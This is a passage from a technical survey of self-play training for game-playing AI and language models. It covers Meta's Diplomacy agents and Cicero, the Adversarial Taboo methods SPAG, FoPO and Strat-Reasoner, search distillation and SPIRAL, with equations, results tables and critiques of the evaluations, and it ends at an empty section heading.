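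Many games end in a draw, and a common scoring rule then gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. A player with 10 centres when the other six have 4 each gets 100/196, or 51%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is a seventh, about 14.3%. The game is zero-sum in that sense, but two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, so the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not apply.

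A group at Meta, including Noam Brown, who had earlier built poker programs that beat professionals, tested how far self-play could go in Diplomacy. They began with the "no-press" version, in which players send no messages and can signal only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, France against Austria on the same map. With seven players, its results depended on who the other players were. It did badly alone against six agents built on human data, although six DORAs easily beat one such agent. The two-player version has the same orders and the same enormous number of possible moves, so the difficulty came from having to cooperate with other players.

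### A convention that only copies share

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two allies, West and East, want to take the province between them. One has to move in while the other supports. If both move, their units collide, and if both support, nobody moves. Each scores 1 if exactly one of them moves and 0 otherwise. The conventions "West leads" and "East leads" work equally well.

Suppose that early in self-play the policy happens to follow "West leads" 60% of the time. With a copy as partner, following that convention scores 0.6 on average and following the other scores 0.4, so training makes "West leads" more common, which widens the gap. Once the policy always follows it, the policy gets the maximum score with its copies. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would score 0.

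Suppose that people follow "East leads" nine times out of ten. When the model plays West, it moves in and usually collides with a person who is also moving in. When it plays East, it offers support to a person who is usually offering support too. It averages 0.1 with people, when it would average 0.9 if it also followed "East leads". Further self-play cannot correct this, because the training games include no people.

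Starting from human play did little to solve the problem, which matters for chat models because they also start from human text. The Meta group tested this with an agent called DNVI, which used DORA's training method but began from networks trained on human games. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, DNVI moved away from human play as training went on. In games among a mixed population of agents, it scored 15%, little better than DORA's 13%.

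### Planning close to human play

The group's solution was to keep pulling the policy toward human play throughout training. Their planning algorithm, DiL-piKL, assumes that each player $i$ wants to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score when the others follow the policies $\pi_{-i}$. The anchor policy $\tau_i$ is a network trained to imitate human games, and $\lambda$ sets how much it costs to depart from it. If the other players' policies stay put, the best policy gives each move $a$ a probability proportional to

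$$\tau_i(a)\, e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every move, so the player imitates people, including their mistakes. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the score outweighs human habit and the method becomes ordinary self-play. For example, suppose people choose move A 20 times as often as move B, but B is worth 3 percentage points more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the player still chooses A about 15 times as often as B. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it chooses them about equally often, and with $\lambda = 0.0001$, it always chooses B.

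In the West and East example, the anchor follows "West leads" 10% of the time. If both players use $\lambda = 1$, they follow it about 4% of the time in the only equilibrium. Self-play then settles on the human convention wherever it starts, and follows it more reliably than people do. With a weaker penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$, following "West leads" more than 99.9% of the time is stable again. A strong penalty rules out this wrong convention, but it also preserves human errors.

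DiL-piKL (short for "distributional lambda") uses a range of $\lambda$ values instead of one. On each turn, a network proposes up to 30 likely moves per player, and the algorithm simulates the turn many times. In each simulation, every player draws a $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and follows the resulting policy, and a value network estimates how good the new position is for each player. The other players therefore behave like a mix of people, some acting from habit and others calculating. The agent itself usually plays with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so it plans against human-like opponents but chooses the strongest reply to them. Self-play training uses the same planning, and the networks learn from the moves and values it produces. The proof that this process converges covers only two-player zero-sum games, so the case for using it with seven players is experimental.

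### The same penalty as in RLHF, for a different reason

DiL-piKL's objective is the same as RLHF's, with the anchor as the reference model, except that it also involves other players. RLHF needs the penalty for diverging from the reference model because its reward model is only an estimate, so a perfect reward model would remove most of that need.

A perfect score would not help in Diplomacy. The score in the West and East example was exact, but self-play still found the wrong convention because a copy of the agent is a poor substitute for a human player. In Diplomacy, the penalty makes up for missing information about the other players.

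RLHF also applies the KL penalty only to the model in training, whereas DiL-piKL applies it to all seven players to predict the six it does not control, then weakens it when choosing its own move. Standard RLHF makes no such predictions, since the user's next message is not part of training. A KL penalty toward ordinary chat text could keep a model's English readable during self-play, but it would keep the model's strategy compatible with people only if the reference model also played the game roughly as people do.

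### The tournament against people

The Meta group tested the method with 62 people, from beginners to experts, who played 200 no-press games. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The people knew that one of the seven players was an AI but not which one. They received hourly pay to remove any financial reason to collude. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus trained with DiL-piKL, and the "High" version used larger values of $\lambda$ in training than the "Low" version. The third agent, BRBot, was trained to beat a pure imitation of human play, and the fourth was DORA.

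| Player | Games | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents and the advantages of some starting positions. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The contractor running the games also ended many of the first 80 or so too early. But the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, and it agrees with the results of games between agents. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest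 and also named one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

### Cicero: a planner that directs a language model

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, November 2022) presented Cicero, which played the full game, including messages between players. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the messages, and a separate planner chose its actions.

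The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, using DiL-piKL with an anchor that also took the messages into account. It then chose Cicero's best response to those predictions. When Cicero was writing to a player, the planner also picked whichever of that player's likely moves would help Cicero most. The language model received this pair of moves, called an intent. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The planner updated the intent whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

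To teach the language model to follow intents, the researchers needed to know the intent behind each message in their data. The data held 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games. The moves players later made did not reliably show what they had intended when they wrote a message, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers trained another model on conversations that appeared truthful and used that model to label every message with the moves the message implied. Experts then rated messages written for 126 game situations. When the language model received intents, 93% of its messages fitted the plan, compared with 83% for a version that received the board state but no intent.

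Several filters then checked each message:

- A set of 16 classifiers looked for nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a small test.
- Another filter removed messages that made the intended moves less likely. In testing it rejected 24% of all messages and caught 65% of those that contradicted the intent.
- A value filter reran the planner as if the message had been sent, and blocked messages that would hurt Cicero, such as one telling a neighbour about a coming attack.

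Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 podcast interview, Brown recalled that Cicero would sometimes deny writing messages that were still visible in the chat. People assumed the other player was tired or drunk. The five-minute turns probably helped to hide such mistakes.

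Cicero's strategy came mostly from outside its language model, which learned only to imitate human messages that matched a given plan. Self-play trained the networks that the planner used to judge moves and positions. The self-play games contained no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Instead, a fixed model of human play approximated how conversation affects people's moves. Cicero also judged messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves, and did not model how a broken promise might damage a relationship in later turns. Its success with people is therefore good evidence for human-regularised planning, but it does not show that self-play can teach a language model to plan what it says.

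Later language models can play without a separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets general chat models play the full game with no special training. The models were passive at first. Mistral-Small, for example, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and telling it to take risks cut this to 40.8%. Training on Diplomacy may also improve a model's performance on other tasks. Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, reports that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy improved by at least 10% on other games and did better on a customer-support test. Duffy runs the company that trained the model. Neither result measures how well it plays Diplomacy with people.

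### Brown's case against the AlphaGo analogy

In the Latent Space interview, Brown, who was by then working at OpenAI, explained why self-play can seem like the next step for language models. AlphaGo first learned from human examples, then improved by using more computation before each move, and became superhuman through self-play. Language models have already gone through the first two stages, learning from human examples and then improving by using more computation before each answer.

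Brown's objection is that Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where the equilibrium strategy that self-play finds is also the one a player wants. In other settings, that strategy may be useless. In his example, one model sets mathematics problems for another and wins whenever the solver fails, so it can ask for 30-digit multiplications, which are hard but teach nothing of interest. He first tried computing an equilibrium for Diplomacy, as he had for poker, but this did not work. He compared the situation to being at a table where everyone else is speaking French, and where it is better to switch to French than to carry on in English. He concluded that "it's not going to be as easy as self-play was in AlphaGo".

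In the mathematics game, the score rewards the wrong thing, whereas in Diplomacy the score is fine but self-play produces a way of playing that does not suit the other players. Human data helps with the second problem but would not by itself fix a badly chosen score.

Later work on two-player zero-sum games fits Brown's argument. Expensive attempts to master Stratego, a war game in which players hide the identities of their pieces from each other, had long failed. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues reached a superhuman level for a few thousand dollars in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025). Their program learned from 163 million games against itself and beat a four-time world champion 15–1 with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

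Driving is closer to Diplomacy, because drivers have their own destinations but share conventions. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW, a driving system trained by self-play without human driving data, went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. But self-play policies also drove the other cars in that test. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, points out that GIGAFLOW's designers also had to tune nine reward terms to get natural driving. Cornelisse and colleagues instead used a simple reward and a KL penalty for diverging from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. When the other cars replayed recorded human journeys, the share of test runs in which the trained car was at fault in a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. But the share in which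 it left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the replayed cars could not react to it.

Some methods reduce the problem without human data. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reports that Other-Play, which is designed to keep agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, did better with people than ordinary self-play in the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports better results with people in the cooking game Overcooked after agents trained with varied partners and kitchens. Both games are much smaller than Diplomacy.

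The strongest reply to Brown is that a capable language model already knows many human conventions and can learn others from a written description. Liao and colleagues' negotiation models were an early sign of this, as they got better at negotiating with people after training only against themselves. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) goes further. Its agents are language models that write a game-playing program, test it in self-play and revise it. The finished programs set new records for cooperating with unfamiliar partners in two cooperative games, including a version of Overcooked. For Hanabi, the researchers gave the agents a plain-language description of human players' conventions. The resulting programs cooperated better than earlier methods with a bot they had not trained with, and a version that used these programs to guide self-play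 also did best with bots trained on human games.

This does answer the convention problem, but it still relies on human knowledge, through pretraining and written instructions instead of a KL penalty. The players in these games also share one score, so nobody has a reason to lie. Language models also can't always guess which convention a partner will use. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) traces most failures to mismatched assumptions about shared conventions. Models often picked a convention by alphabetical order, and some changed their play when the researchers only renamed the actions "red light" and "blue light".

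## Adversarial Taboo, and later training that looks ahead to the opponent's reply

Adversarial Taboo is a conversation game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a secret target word and tries to get the defender to say it without realizing it is the target. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word, but loses by saying the word itself. A defender who thinks they know the word can guess it, which wins the game if right and loses it if wrong. If nobody has won after a set number of turns, the game is a draw.

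Adversarial Taboo, unlike Diplomacy, is a two-player zero-sum game, the kind in which self-play has its best theoretical support. It is unusual among such games because it consists of ordinary conversation. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019), by Yao, Zhong and colleagues, introduced the game and used two neural networks to judge whether the players' messages were fluent and relevant.

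Attacking is difficult because the question most likely to make the defender say the word is also the one most likely to reveal it. In one game between copies of a model, the word was "momentum". The attacker asked what property keeps a ball moving in the same direction, and the defender answered "momentum" and lost. In another, the word was "panda", and the defender guessed it after three hints about a black-and-white animal from China and won.

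### How SPAG trains on the game

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, used Taboo to train two open-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. They call the method SPAG. A program decides each game by searching the messages for the target word and its plural and verb forms, so training needs neither human raters nor a reward model. It has four stages:

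1. GPT-4 plays both sides, with one game for each of 30,000 common words. The smaller model learns to imitate the winner's turns, with a KL penalty toward its original weights. Cheng and colleagues added this stage because the smaller models did not reliably follow the rules.
2. A frozen copy of the resulting model plays both sides, using a list of 50,000 words and at most five turns per game.
3. The model trains on the recorded games. This is offline reinforcement learning, because the model plays no new games while its weights are changing.
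4. The improved model replaces the old copy and the process repeats, for three rounds in all.

If $\mu$ is the attacker's policy and $\nu$ the defender's, the aim is

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu \times \nu}\,[R(\tau)]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the attacker wins, −1 if the defender wins and 0 for a draw. In the offline stage, training maximises the following quantity for each role:

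$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{games won}}\Big[\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\,A_t \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})\Big]$$

The fraction compares how likely the new model and the frozen copy are to produce the recorded message, which corrects for the copy having played the games. The KL penalty keeps the new model close to the copy. Another term trains the model to imitate answers from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 general instructions, so that it keeps its other abilities.

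The average covers only games the role won. Cheng and colleagues found that negative advantages made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability, so they dropped the loser's turns. A bad turn in a lost game therefore gets no penalty, as with the filter Liao and colleagues used for negotiation.

A player's last turn gets the largest share of the final reward, and each earlier turn gets 0.8 times as much as that player's next one. Because the two copies are equally strong, Cheng and colleagues also treat the expected result as zero in every situation, so a turn's advantage equals its share of the final reward. This is a rough approximation, since an attacker who has already described a panda three times is likely to lose.

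### Small gains on reasoning tests

The main claim for SPAG is that playing Taboo improves general reasoning. It rests on eight benchmarks, seven of them multiple-choice, covering science questions, logic, common sense and general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues summarise them with a geometric mean:

| Version | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Alpaca instructions only, best of three rounds | 50.82 | 53.68 |
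| Imitation of GPT-4's Taboo games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca instructions | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 52.58 | 56.75 |

Both models improved in every round, which is the best evidence for the method. But imitating GPT-4 accounts for about a third of LLaMA's total gain and about half of Baichuan's. The fairest comparison for the first round of self-play is with a control model trained on Alpaca instructions after imitation, since self-play training also included that data. After the first round, LLaMA scored 0.49 points higher than its control and Baichuan 0.29 points higher. Cheng and colleagues report no error bars, citing the computation required, so chance could explain differences this small.

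The later rounds have no equivalent control. More instruction data is unlikely to explain their gains, because training on Alpaca alone stopped helping LLaMA after two rounds and made Baichuan worse from the start. However, Baichuan's score on the general-knowledge test fell from 59.00 to 57.75 over its full training.

Cheng and colleagues also tried two guessing games in which neither player tries to trick the other, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. LLaMA scored lower after training on these games than after Taboo, which they take as evidence that competition matters. But in Twenty Questions, imitation lowered the score from 49.17 to 46.43, and self-play then raised it by 1.36 points, nearly as much as the 1.47 gained in the first round of Taboo. Self-play in Guess My City lowered the score by 0.68 points, perhaps because the game covers a narrower range of topics. The comparison therefore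 does not separate the effect of competition from the effects of the choice of words and the quality of the imitated games.

Cheng and colleagues also did not train a model against a fixed opponent, so the results do not show that the opponent had to be a copy of the model. The benchmarks provide little evidence about planning. One tests whether a model can give the right next line in a conversation, but none requires it to choose a message for its effect several turns later.

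The models' win rate against GPT-4 rose with each round of training. However, the 168 test words were names of everyday objects that the training list probably included, and GPT-4 was the player the models had first learned to imitate. Games and messages both became shorter during training. Cheng and colleagues note that their reward favours short games, and they did not study whether the models had learned to bluff or cheat.

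### A question that loses two turns later

In an invented game, the target word is "umbrella". The attacker first asks what people hold over their heads when it rains, since the obvious answer would win the attacker the game at once. The defender sees the trap and answers "a newspaper". The attacker asks for something made for the purpose, and the defender suggests a hood. On the third turn, the attacker asks what folds up and stands by the front door. The defender announces that the target word is "umbrella" and wins.

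The first question already gave away the topic, and the later ones made things worse. A less obvious first question would have been what to pack for a week in Scotland, since the answer might include an umbrella.

If SPAG trained on the attacker's turns in this game, their rewards would be about −0.26, −0.33 and −0.41, so the opening question would be penalized least. (These rewards add up to −1, as Cheng and colleagues intend, although their printed formula gives a smaller total.) In practice, the opening question isn't penalized at all, because the attacker lost and training ignores its turns.

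Over many games, this can reinforce the wrong question. Suppose the tempting question wins at once in 30% of games and loses on the third turn in the rest. The quieter question wins half the time, and its games always last three turns. The quieter question is clearly better, but its average credit depends on how training divides up the reward:

| Credit for the opening question | Tempting question | Quieter question |
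|---|---|---|
| Final result given in full to every turn | −0.40 | 0 |
| SPAG's reward, if training used lost games | +0.12 | 0 |
| SPAG's reward, using won games only | +0.30 | +0.13 |

If the attacker wins in one turn, its only question gets the full reward, but if it wins in three, its opening question gets about a quarter of that. SPAG would therefore train the attacker to prefer the tempting question until the defender learned to avoid the trap. Giving every turn the full result would correct this flaw in SPAG's reward. MARSHAL, a later self-play method, also changes how each turn gets credit.

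Even a well-divided terminal reward does not require the attacker to predict what the defender will say next. Three methods from 2026 try to train this skill more directly.

### Foresight Optimization: allowing for what the opponent will learn

In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Duan and colleagues change the training objective to account for how the other player will learn. They tested OpenAI's o3 on Taboo and found that it defended fairly well but struggled as attacker. This fits the idea that interpreting clues is easier for a model than anticipating how someone will respond to them.

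Ordinary training improves one player's policy as if the other's will stay the same. Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO) assumes that the other player will also take a small learning step. If $O_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ is the first player's objective when the two players use weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, FoPO approximates its value after that step:

$$O_1(\theta,\theta+\Delta\theta) \;\approx\; O_1(\theta,\theta) + \Delta\theta^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2} O_1, \qquad \Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} O_2$$

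The step $\Delta\theta$ moves the second player toward higher reward, and $\eta$, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much weight the method gives it. The added term measures how that step would change the first player's result. Earlier methods based on the same idea needed second derivatives that require too much computation for a large model, so FoPO leaves out part of the calculation.

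The effect is easier to see at the start of an update, before the policy has moved away from the one that played the games. Working through the derivation at that point, the added term changes the credit for a message from $A_t$ to

$$A_t\,\big(1 + c\,A'_{t+1}\big)$$

where $A'_{t+1}$ is the opponent's advantage for the next reply. The positive number $c$ is $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient of that reply's log-probability. If the reply was bad for the opponent, the opponent will learn to stop giving it, so the first player gets less credit for a message that relied on it. If the reply was good for the opponent, the message that allowed it gets more blame.

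Wang and colleagues give the winner's last turn a reward of +1 and the loser's −1, and multiply by 0.8 for each earlier turn by the same player. In the umbrella game, the opening question therefore gets −0.64. If advantages equal these rewards and $c$ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the foresight term increases the penalty to −0.84. When the same question wins at once, the term cuts its reward from +1 to +0.5, because the win depended on a mistake the defender will learn to avoid. The tempting question's average falls from −0.15 to −0.44, and the quieter question's from 0 to −0.20. Wang and colleagues' reward already favoured the quieter question, and the foresight term widens the gap.

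This correction is sensible, but it accounts for the opponent's next learning step, and the model still does not have to predict a reply before it writes. Training can only indirectly improve how well the model anticipates replies during play, by reinforcing certain messages.

#### Cooperative and competitive results

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B on Taboo and on a game called Cooperative RSA. In Cooperative RSA, a speaker and a listener see the same list of objects, but only the speaker knows the target. The speaker names one feature per turn, and both players score more if the listener finds the target quickly. A good listener also considers what else the speaker could have said. In one example, "circle" fits three objects, but the listener can rule out the rough one because a speaker who meant that object would have said "rough".

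The models first imitated example dialogues and then learned from recorded games against copies of themselves. In the cooperative game, pairs that included a FoPO model scored higher, especially when that model was the listener. In Taboo, FoPO models won clearly more often than models trained with ordinary PPO. GRPO also worked in Taboo, and adding the foresight term improved it further, but in the cooperative game, models trained with GRPO often collapsed into repeating a single token. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because GRPO penalised games that succeeded a little more slowly than average.

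To test transfer, the researchers used seven games from γ-Bench, a collection of game-theory tasks that includes an auction. The average scores were:

| Trained on | Llama, PPO | Llama, FoPO | Qwen, PPO | Qwen, FoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative game | 56.2 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Taboo | 56.7 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Both | 56.7 | 60.1 | 62.1 | 64.3 |

FoPO was better in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The gains over the untrained models are less clear, because Wang and colleagues report an average of 51.49 for untrained Qwen, but the seven scores they list for it average 57.7. Measured from 57.7, imitating Taboo dialogues raised Qwen's average only to 58.0, and most of its later gain came from reinforcement learning.

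It is also uncertain whether foresight explains FoPO's advantage over PPO. FoPO beat PPO by 0.7 to 2.4 points even when the models trained on Twenty Questions and Guess My City, which have no opponent to outwit. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the method generalises, but the added term may simply make training more effective. FoPO also takes 3 to 3.5 times as long to train as PPO, and they did not compare the two with equal computing time.

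### Strat-Reasoner: rewarding accurate beliefs about the other player

He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, require the model to write down what it thinks the other player is thinking. On each turn, the model reasons freely and then fills in four statements:

- what the opponent intended by its last move
- what the opponent expects the model to do now
- what the model itself intends
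- what the model expects the opponent to do next

The opponent fills in the same statements, so these beliefs can be checked during training. An LLM judge, the untrained base model, compares the first statement with the opponent's stated intention, the second with the opponent's stated prediction, and the fourth with the opponent's actual next move. It scores each comparison from 0 to 1, and the average measures how well the model understood the other player on that turn. During play, neither player sees the other's reasoning.

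For each turn, the model generates two alternative pieces of reasoning. Training compares their scores in the same way as GRPO, and adds the result to the advantage from the game:

$$A_{\text{total}} = A_{\text{game}} + 0.2\,A_{\text{belief}}$$

When there are only two alternatives, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one about +1 and the worse one about −1, however close their scores were. The belief reward therefore adds or subtracts about 0.2, while a tic-tac-toe win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

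He and colleagues did not train on Taboo, but their method would treat the umbrella question differently from FoPO. Suppose the attacker asks it and predicts that the defender will fall into the trap, but the defender mentions a newspaper instead. The prediction scores badly, and if another piece of reasoning predicted a guarded answer, the mistaken one loses 0.2 for that turn, whatever happens later. But an attacker who asked the same poor question and correctly predicted the newspaper would gain 0.2. The belief reward trains the model only to predict the reply, so the model can learn to choose a better question only from the result of the game.

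The check on the next move also has a weakness. Only one of the two alternatives continues the game, but the judge compares both predictions with the opponent's reply to that one. If the other alternative proposed a different move, it may have correctly predicted the reply to that move, which was never played.

#### What the 22.1% measures

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which has three cards) and MiniHanabi (a cooperative card game). They trained a separate model for each of the two roles in each game, so this is not strictly self-play. They then tested the models on larger, related games: Connect Four, Leduc poker and SimpleHanabi.

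The reported average improvement of 22.1% is relative to untrained Qwen3-4B and does not measure conversation or play with people. It matches the average percentage gain across all 14 scores for these six games, with different roles and opponent strengths scored separately. The average gain was about 25% on the trained games and 19% on the held-out ones. The opponent was a tree-search program in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and a program using exact or approximate equilibrium play in poker. In the Hanabi games, the score was the team's result.

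Strat-Reasoner's average lead over the untrained model, 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, includes everything it gained from practising the games as well as any effect of the belief reward. The comparison with MARSHAL, which has no such reward, is a better guide to the reward's value. Strat-Reasoner did better on 12 of the 14 scores, with an average lead of 4.6 points. Much of that lead came from Kuhn poker and from moving first in tic-tac-toe, and other differences in training may have contributed.

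He and colleagues tested the belief reward separately only in MiniHanabi. Without it, the model did not improve beyond the baseline even though it still wrote the four statements, so the prompt alone was not enough. With a reward weight of 0.2, the final score was 2.37 out of 4, but with 0.3 the score reached 2.32 and then fell to 1.81. Predicting a partner is especially useful in a cooperative game, so the result may not carry over to competitive ones.

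### Self-Play Search Distillation: learning from another player's search

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used networks separate from the language model for self-play. They trained one for each of four board games: Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and a mixture of tic-tac-toe and chess. Before each move, the network runs 50 simulations of how the game might continue. This kind of search, which AlphaGo also used, shows which moves the network considered as well as the one it chose.

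A program turns each search into a short text for training the language model. The text covers the chosen move, the most-searched alternative and, where available, one likely reply by the opponent. The program replays these moves under the rules to check that everything in the text is true. It contrasts the two moves only if the search rated the chosen one clearly higher or the chosen one led to a better result in the replay. One Connect Four example recommends column 4 over the "tempting" column 7 and mentions that the opponent can reply in column 1. The text leaves out the search's numerical ratings. A fifth of the roughly 15,600 examples are instead questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

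The researchers trained the language model on these texts in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning. In the second, the model generated its own answer, and a frozen teacher received both that answer and the search text. Training then moved the model's probability for each next token toward the teacher's. The second method worked better for most models, probably because it corrected the model's own answers. The model received no search results during testing.

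In the umbrella game, search could play out both the tempting question and the quieter one about the trip to Scotland, which the attacker did not ask. It would find that the first averages −0.4 and the second 0, and recommend the second. Neither FoPO nor Strat-Reasoner makes this comparison directly. Search is harder in Taboo than in Connect Four, which has at most seven legal moves and an exact simulator, because a Taboo player can write any sentence and the defender's reply is uncertain. Rollouts like those Lewis and colleagues used for negotiation are one way to handle this, but they work only as well as the simulated opponent.

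#### Whether planning improved

Qwen3-4B-Base improved the most. Its win rate on 15 held-out board games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. A control model, trained by the same method on examples from a simple rule-based player that did no search, won 35% of its games and scored 33.9 in mathematics. Training on examples produced without search therefore gave two-thirds of the improvement in games and over three-quarters of that in mathematics.

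The remaining difference in win rate is weak evidence. All the win rates for this model are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a test of about 20 games, and a ten-point lead would then be two games. Another score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half, should be at least as high as the win rate but is lower, at 39.9%. One of the held-out games, 6×6 Othello, also closely resembles a training game.

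Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on rose from 53.7% to 62.7% in games, compared with 55.8% for the control, but its mathematics score hardly changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, search was no better than the control in games and slightly worse in mathematics.

Winning unfamiliar board games requires some looking ahead, so the results are indirect evidence of better planning. But Molfetta and colleagues report no results on a dedicated planning test, though they cite one, PlanBench. Their closest analysis to such a test uses a method from *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), by Chen, Li and colleagues, for recovering the moves a model considers from its written reasoning. Molfetta and colleagues checked the model's final choices against a fresh search and found that it won more often when it chose moves that the search also preferred.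 They compared the trained model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, but not with the same model before training, so the analysis links good moves to wins without showing that training made the model look further ahead.

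## SPIRAL: small zero-sum games and transfer to mathematics

SPIRAL trains a language model by self-play on three small games, then tests it on mathematics and science questions. Like SPAG, it is based on the idea that competition teaches reasoning useful elsewhere, but the reported gains are much larger. Liu and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5 without training it on any mathematics problems.

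### Three games and one policy

The training games are:

- Tic-tac-toe, in which both players see everything.
- Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in a chip, receives one card and can check, bet, call or fold. A good player sometimes bluffs by betting with a jack.
- Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources such as wood and gold through offers and counteroffers. Each resource is worth a different amount to each player. Because the reward is zero-sum, a trade that benefits both players can still leave one of them the loser.

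In SPIRAL, one policy plays both sides and learns only from the final result of each game. Unlike SPAG, SPIRAL plays new games after every update and learns from losses as well as wins. A full run has 400 updates with 128 samples each, or 51,200 turns, and takes about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Those turns probably make up on the order of 10,000 games, a tiny fraction of the number the superhuman Stratego program played.

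At the start of training, games lasted an average of 1.7 moves. Winning tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many of these games must have ended when a player lost by making an invalid move. The average rose to 7.6 moves after 128 updates and 9.6 by the end. Much of the early training therefore taught the model to follow the rules, as early training did for GPT-3.5 in Deal or No Deal.

### A separate baseline for each role

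SPIRAL's separate running baselines for each game $G$ and seat $p$ are what Liu and colleagues call role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE):

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p(\tau), \qquad A_{G,p}(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, so the second averages −0.4. If the first player wins, its advantage is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the second player wins, its advantage is 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4. The loser's advantage is the negative of the winner's in each case. An unexpected win therefore changes the policy more than twice as much as an expected one. The published procedure updates the baseline just before subtracting it, which makes every advantage 5% smaller.

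A single baseline for both seats would change nothing, because the two players' results always add up to zero and so their average is zero. The seats did differ in practice, with the first player winning 42.7% of games between copies of the model at the start of training and 62.4% at the end. The early disadvantage probably arose because the first player also has the first chance to make an invalid move.

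Without RAE, the model's written reasoning had shrunk from roughly 3,500 characters to almost nothing after about 200 updates. A typical reply left the space for reasoning empty and gave only the move "bet". The model's mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues call this thinking collapse. They blame noisy updates, which they believe swing the policy between extremes until it settles on very short replies.

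Noise may not fully explain the collapse, since in a game without draws where the first player averages +0.4, the baseline only reduces the average squared advantage from 1 to 0.84. Whatever its cause, the collapse shows a weakness in using small games to teach reasoning. A few memorised rules are enough to play Kuhn poker fairly well, so the reward does little to encourage the model to keep writing out its reasoning.

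### Gains on eight benchmarks

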